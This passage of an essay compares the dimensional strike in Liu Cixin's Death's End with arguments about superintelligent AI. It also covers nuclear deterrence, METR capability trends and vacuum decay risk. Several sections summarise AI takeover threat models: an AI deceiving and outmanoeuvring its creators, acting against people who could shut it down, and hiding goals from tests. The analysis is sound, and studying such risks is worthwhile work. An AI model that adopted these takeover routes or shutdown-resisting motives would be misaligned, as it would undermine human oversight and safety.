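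Sixth Tone's *How to Win an Argument in Eight Characters* (2025), an opinion piece about Chinese social media, also focuses on the shared damage. Users dismiss opponents with single characters that mark them as clichéd, biased or trying too hard. The piece uses the foil as a metaphor for the result, which it calls "a zero-sum game with no winners, only losers". A game that everyone loses is not zero-sum, but the metaphor keeps the shared damage, which the sporting use of the phrase leaves out.

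### Morality as weakness

Zhang describes a harsher reading online, in which Chinese techno-nationalists known as the "industrial party" (工业党) use the trilogy to present morality as weakness. Their favourite example is Cheng Xin. Online critics call her a *baizuo* ("white left") and a *shengmu* ("holy mother"), insults for people they consider naively progressive or too compassionate. One columnist compares Norway's politicians to her and the mass murderer Anders Breivik to Wade. In a popular discussion of why humanity chose Cheng Xin as Swordholder, the top answers, including one from the Communist Youth League with more than 80,000 votes, compare Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States.

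The plot offers these readers plenty of evidence. The Trisolarans put Luo Ji's "degree of deterrence" at about 90 per cent, Wade's at 100 and Cheng Xin's at only 10. Zhang accepts that a novel can depict a brutal world without recommending it, as *1984* does, and does not think that the trilogy endorses totalitarianism. But Zhang objects that Liu sets up a total threat under which compassion leads to destruction and survival depends on ruthlessness, and that he presents compassion as feminine. A strike that leaves no second attempt suits this scheme because it can make a single act of mercy fatal to everyone. Zhang prefers Liu's earlier story *The Village Teacher*, in which a far stronger civilization is also about to destroy Earth but first tests some of the people there. It spares the planet because a dying teacher has made his pupils memorise Newton's laws.

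Berard also criticizes how the novel treats gender, but he points out that Liu does not condemn Cheng Xin. The survivors she meets tell her that the decisions were complicated and that nobody could have known what was right. Liu himself is less forgiving in remarks that Zhang quotes, saying that Cheng Xin cares only about the peace of her own conscience and that truly selfless people would think of humanity as a whole.

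The novel contains a stronger reply to the techno-nationalists than Liu has given. Singer's people hide well and destroy other civilizations without hesitation, yet they are losing their war.

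## What the strike can teach about advanced AI and cosmic threats

The dimensional strike has no established place in writing about AI safety, though it looks like a natural parable for arguments about advanced AI, which also concern what happens when one side has an enormous lead in technology. The writers on AI discussed below don't use it in their arguments, and Liu didn't mention it when someone asked him about AI and the trilogy in March 2026.

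### Liu on AI

*现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The Pull of Reality and the Boundaries of Imagination", 2026) is the transcript of a panel at a Chinese science fiction convention. The moderator, an investor named Mi Lei, asked Liu how he would write the trilogy if he added powerful AI to it. Liu answered by discussing his story *The Wandering Earth*, in which humanity moves the whole planet to escape a disaster in the Solar System. If he rewrote it now, he said, people could also upload their minds into a small machine that could carry everyone away. That would have helped the humans of *Death's End* too, since escape became unpopular there when few could get a place on a ship.

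Liu worries about a gradual loss of control to AI, which he calls a road of no return. In his account, people hand over minor tasks, then important decisions, and finally much of the running of society. An AI might give this power back if they asked, but by then they would neither want it nor be able to use it. He used neither the foil nor the dark forest argument to describe this danger.

He also repeated someone else's comparison of AI to an express train that passes people in an instant and then pulls away. The comparison describes a technological asymmetry without an attack. He doubts that merging with machines would help, because a small human part would add little to a much greater intelligence.

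The other panellists disagreed about the danger. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, expects people to delegate writing and checking software to AI until they can no longer do it themselves. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan does not think AI will really threaten humanity, and finds it much less clever than he is on questions in his field.

### Means nobody could foresee

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would defeat humanity in ways people cannot predict. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who had no reason to suspect that the Spanish ships carried guns. They also draw a comparison with chess, where a weak player can predict that a strong program will win but not which moves it will make. Being unable to describe how an AI would win is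 therefore little reassurance.

The point about prediction is fair, but both players in chess start with the same pieces. A program that started without most of its pieces could lose to a much weaker player. Whether an AI would win therefore depends on its resources as well as its intelligence.

In Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008), humans live in a simulation run by slow-witted aliens, who communicate by making stars flicker. In a later video adaptation, a million years of human work take about three hours on the aliens' clocks. The humans start with very little, but they deduce the aliens' physics from a few images, get access to the aliens' version of the internet and trick them into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines. The humans win even though they live in three dimensions and the aliens live in five.

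Critics of the story object that its humans have a whole universe in which to build computers and run experiments, while an AI has only the computers and data it is given. It cannot deduce facts that its data don't determine, however fast it thinks. Weaker AI systems would also come first, and their failures could serve as warnings.

The objection works well against the story, in which the humans learn an implausible amount from very little. It is less reassuring when companies have connected an AI to the internet and their own systems, because each connection gives the AI more information and more ways to act. But unlike Singer's people, who already own the foil, such an AI would still have to acquire its weapons in a world that people control, perhaps while they were watching.

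The means of attack might also be less exotic than the foil. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that pairs thirteen risks from superintelligence with historical cases, attributes Cortés's victory over the Aztecs to good timing, terror and alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Aztecs could have understood all of these. The essay makes a similar point about Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. The operators knew what computers and centrifuges were but did not realise they were under attack.

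### Destruction without hatred

Singer feels no hatred for the people he kills, and a superintelligent AI might feel none either. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that human wishes would stop mattering once people lost the power to enforce them, whether or not the AI was hostile. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. An AI trying to cure cancer and one trying to calculate the digits of pi both need computers and energy, and both will fail if someone switches them off. One of the essay's precedents is the British colonisation of Australia, where settlers seized land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible.

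Unlike the settlers, Singer strikes because of what humanity might become. He wants nothing in the Solar System, and his weapon ruins it. An AI might have a similar reason to act against people if they could shut it down or build a rival to it. The two motives call for different defences. A black domain would have reassured Singer by proving humanity harmless, but harmlessness would not protect people from an AI that wanted their land and electricity.

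The comparison is weakest on the origin of the danger. Singer's victims do not know that he exists, so they have no chance to examine him. People build and train AI systems, and they can test a system before releasing it and change it if they dislike the results. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers grow these systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its developers want, but developers cannot tell from this what goals it has acquired. If they are right, a test could miss a dangerous goal. Still, even an unreliable test will catch some failures, and developers can run it again on every new version.

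### Breakthroughs and nuclear deterrence

The Bunker Project failed because the attacker used a different weapon from the one the project was built to withstand. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers whether AI could make nuclear deterrence fail in a similar way. Deterrence works because a state that attacks first expects enough of its enemy's weapons to survive for a devastating reply, so nuclear powers hide some of their weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. AI might find all the mobile launchers, make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide, or produce a missile defence good enough to stop any reply. It might also lead to breakthroughs that nobody can yet foresee. The paper suggests that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

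The foil works against every shelter at once because all the shelters are in the space that collapses. Nuclear forces are harder to defeat together, since finding submarines does not reveal missile trucks on land. An attacker also has to destroy nearly everything. Suppose a state has 100 hidden warheads, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 per cent (0.99^100), so at least one will probably survive. If a missile defence could reliably stop the last few, the attacker would not need to destroy every warhead. The greatest danger may therefore come from several breakthroughs together. Building the necessary sensors and interceptors would take time and might alert other states.

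Rivals who expect such a breakthrough may act before it arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These proposals resemble the dark forest argument's fear of a technological explosion more than they resemble the foil. Neither attack happened, even though the stronger side knew exactly where its rival was both times.

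Hendrycks and colleagues want to make this kind of fear stabilising. They describe a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. This works only if states can see what their rivals are building and make their own threats clear, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency about data centres and clear communication about how a conflict would escalate. The system is close to Luo Ji's truce and nearly the opposite of the dark forest, where everyone hides and nobody gives a warning.

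### The gap in late 2026

How far any of this applies depends on the size of the gap between AI systems and people. The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

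The trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

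Models do worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But within a year, METR's rating of the best models on evaluation design rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

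The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65 per cent by the standards Epoch applies to people. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was averaging 82 per cent, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

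Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths projected from the chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would be only a year and a half behind the projections if it improved at METR's pace. But Naam finds that task lengths in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, which would make the delay longer.

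People can still assess much of what current AI models do and find its faults, so the gap between humans and AI is not yet like the one between Singer and humanity. Models are already ahead of skilled people on some tasks and behind them on others. The speed of change is more worrying than the current size of the gap, because a defence that works against this year's models may fail against next year's.

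### Vacuum decay

The foil's nearest counterpart in physics is vacuum decay, which would also change the conditions that matter depends on. The vacuum, or empty space, may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hill, but nobody knows whether a lower state exists. If a small region fell into one, it would form a bubble that expanded at essentially the speed of light and converted the space it passed through. Matter as we know it probably could not exist inside the bubble. The process could start without an attacker, either by chance or in a high-energy collision.

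Vacuum decay would give even less warning than the foil. The foil's plane spreads more slowly than light, so the people on Pluto can watch the planets fall into it and Halo has time to leave. A vacuum bubble would arrive with the light that showed it coming, so nobody would see it, and a light-speed ship would help only people who happened to have left already.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) explains that Earth's survival for 4.6 billion years does not show that such bubbles are rare, because observers can only find themselves in places that have survived. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet it had never reached.

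Tegmark and Bostrom therefore use the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles reach any given region at a constant average rate of one every τ years, the chance that the region is still intact after t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than to last 5 billion, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom combine this survival chance with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and rule out a τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. The risk is then at most about one in a billion per year, or less than one in ten million per century.

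Tegmark and Bostrom at first applied the argument to other catastrophes. The physicist Adrian Kent objected, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that it works only if a catastrophe can also stop planets from forming. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so frequent asteroid strikes would not make late planets rarer relative to early ones. A vacuum bubble, however, would stop planets from forming later in the space it had converted. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and use Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay.

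The risk of vacuum decay may also have a lower limit. If the universe lasted forever, random fluctuations in empty space might produce so many short-lived observers that they would vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Vacuum decay could end the universe before that happened. In *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, Don Page (2007) calculates that for decay to come soon enough, the annual risk would have to be more than one in a hundred billion. He offers this as only one possibility, but if he is right, the annual risk is between that figure and Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit of one in a billion.

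These figures do not cover a dark forest strike. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit applies to dangers whose frequency does not depend on human activity, but in the novel a human broadcast leads Singer to the Solar System. Tegmark and Bostrom also assume a roughly constant rate throughout cosmic history, but no strike could happen until someone had built the weapons.

Another part of their paper does apply to the foil. If destruction spread more slowly than light, they note, astronomers would see dark regions in the sky where it had already passed. Flattened space might not look dark, but regions of collapsed stars ought to look strange. If civilizations regularly used dimensional weapons, as Guan Yifan says they do, some of the damage should be visible from Earth. Astronomers have found none, which is some evidence against a universe like Liu's, though it does not rule out collapses that are small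 or so recent that their light has not reached us.

### What a story can prove

In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Yudkowsky warned against reasoning from stories about AI as if they were past cases. People may do this with *The Terminator* even though they know it never happened. Writers choose events that make a good story, and readers then start from the story's outcome when they predict the future and adjust too little. Vivid details make this worse because they make a story easier to believe, even though each one makes it less likely to be true.

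The warning applies to both *Death's End* and "That Alien Message". Liu decided that the foil would work, so its success in the novel is not evidence about how likely such a weapon is. A story can still expose an assumption, such as the one behind the Bunker Project that the next attack will resemble the last. Readers then have to examine real defences to find out whether they rest on the same assumption.

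*Precedents for the Unprecedented* turns to history for this reason. Its conquests did happen, and they show that a small force can take over a much larger society. But the essay, written with extensive help from AI, selects cases in which the stronger side won. Estimating how often that happens would also require counting failures, such as Italy's defeat by Ethiopia at Adwa in 1896. Some of the victories also had other causes. The essay notes that Pizarro arrived in an Inca Empire weakened by disease and civil war.

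The historical record is also biased in the other direction, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom give. It could never include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one.
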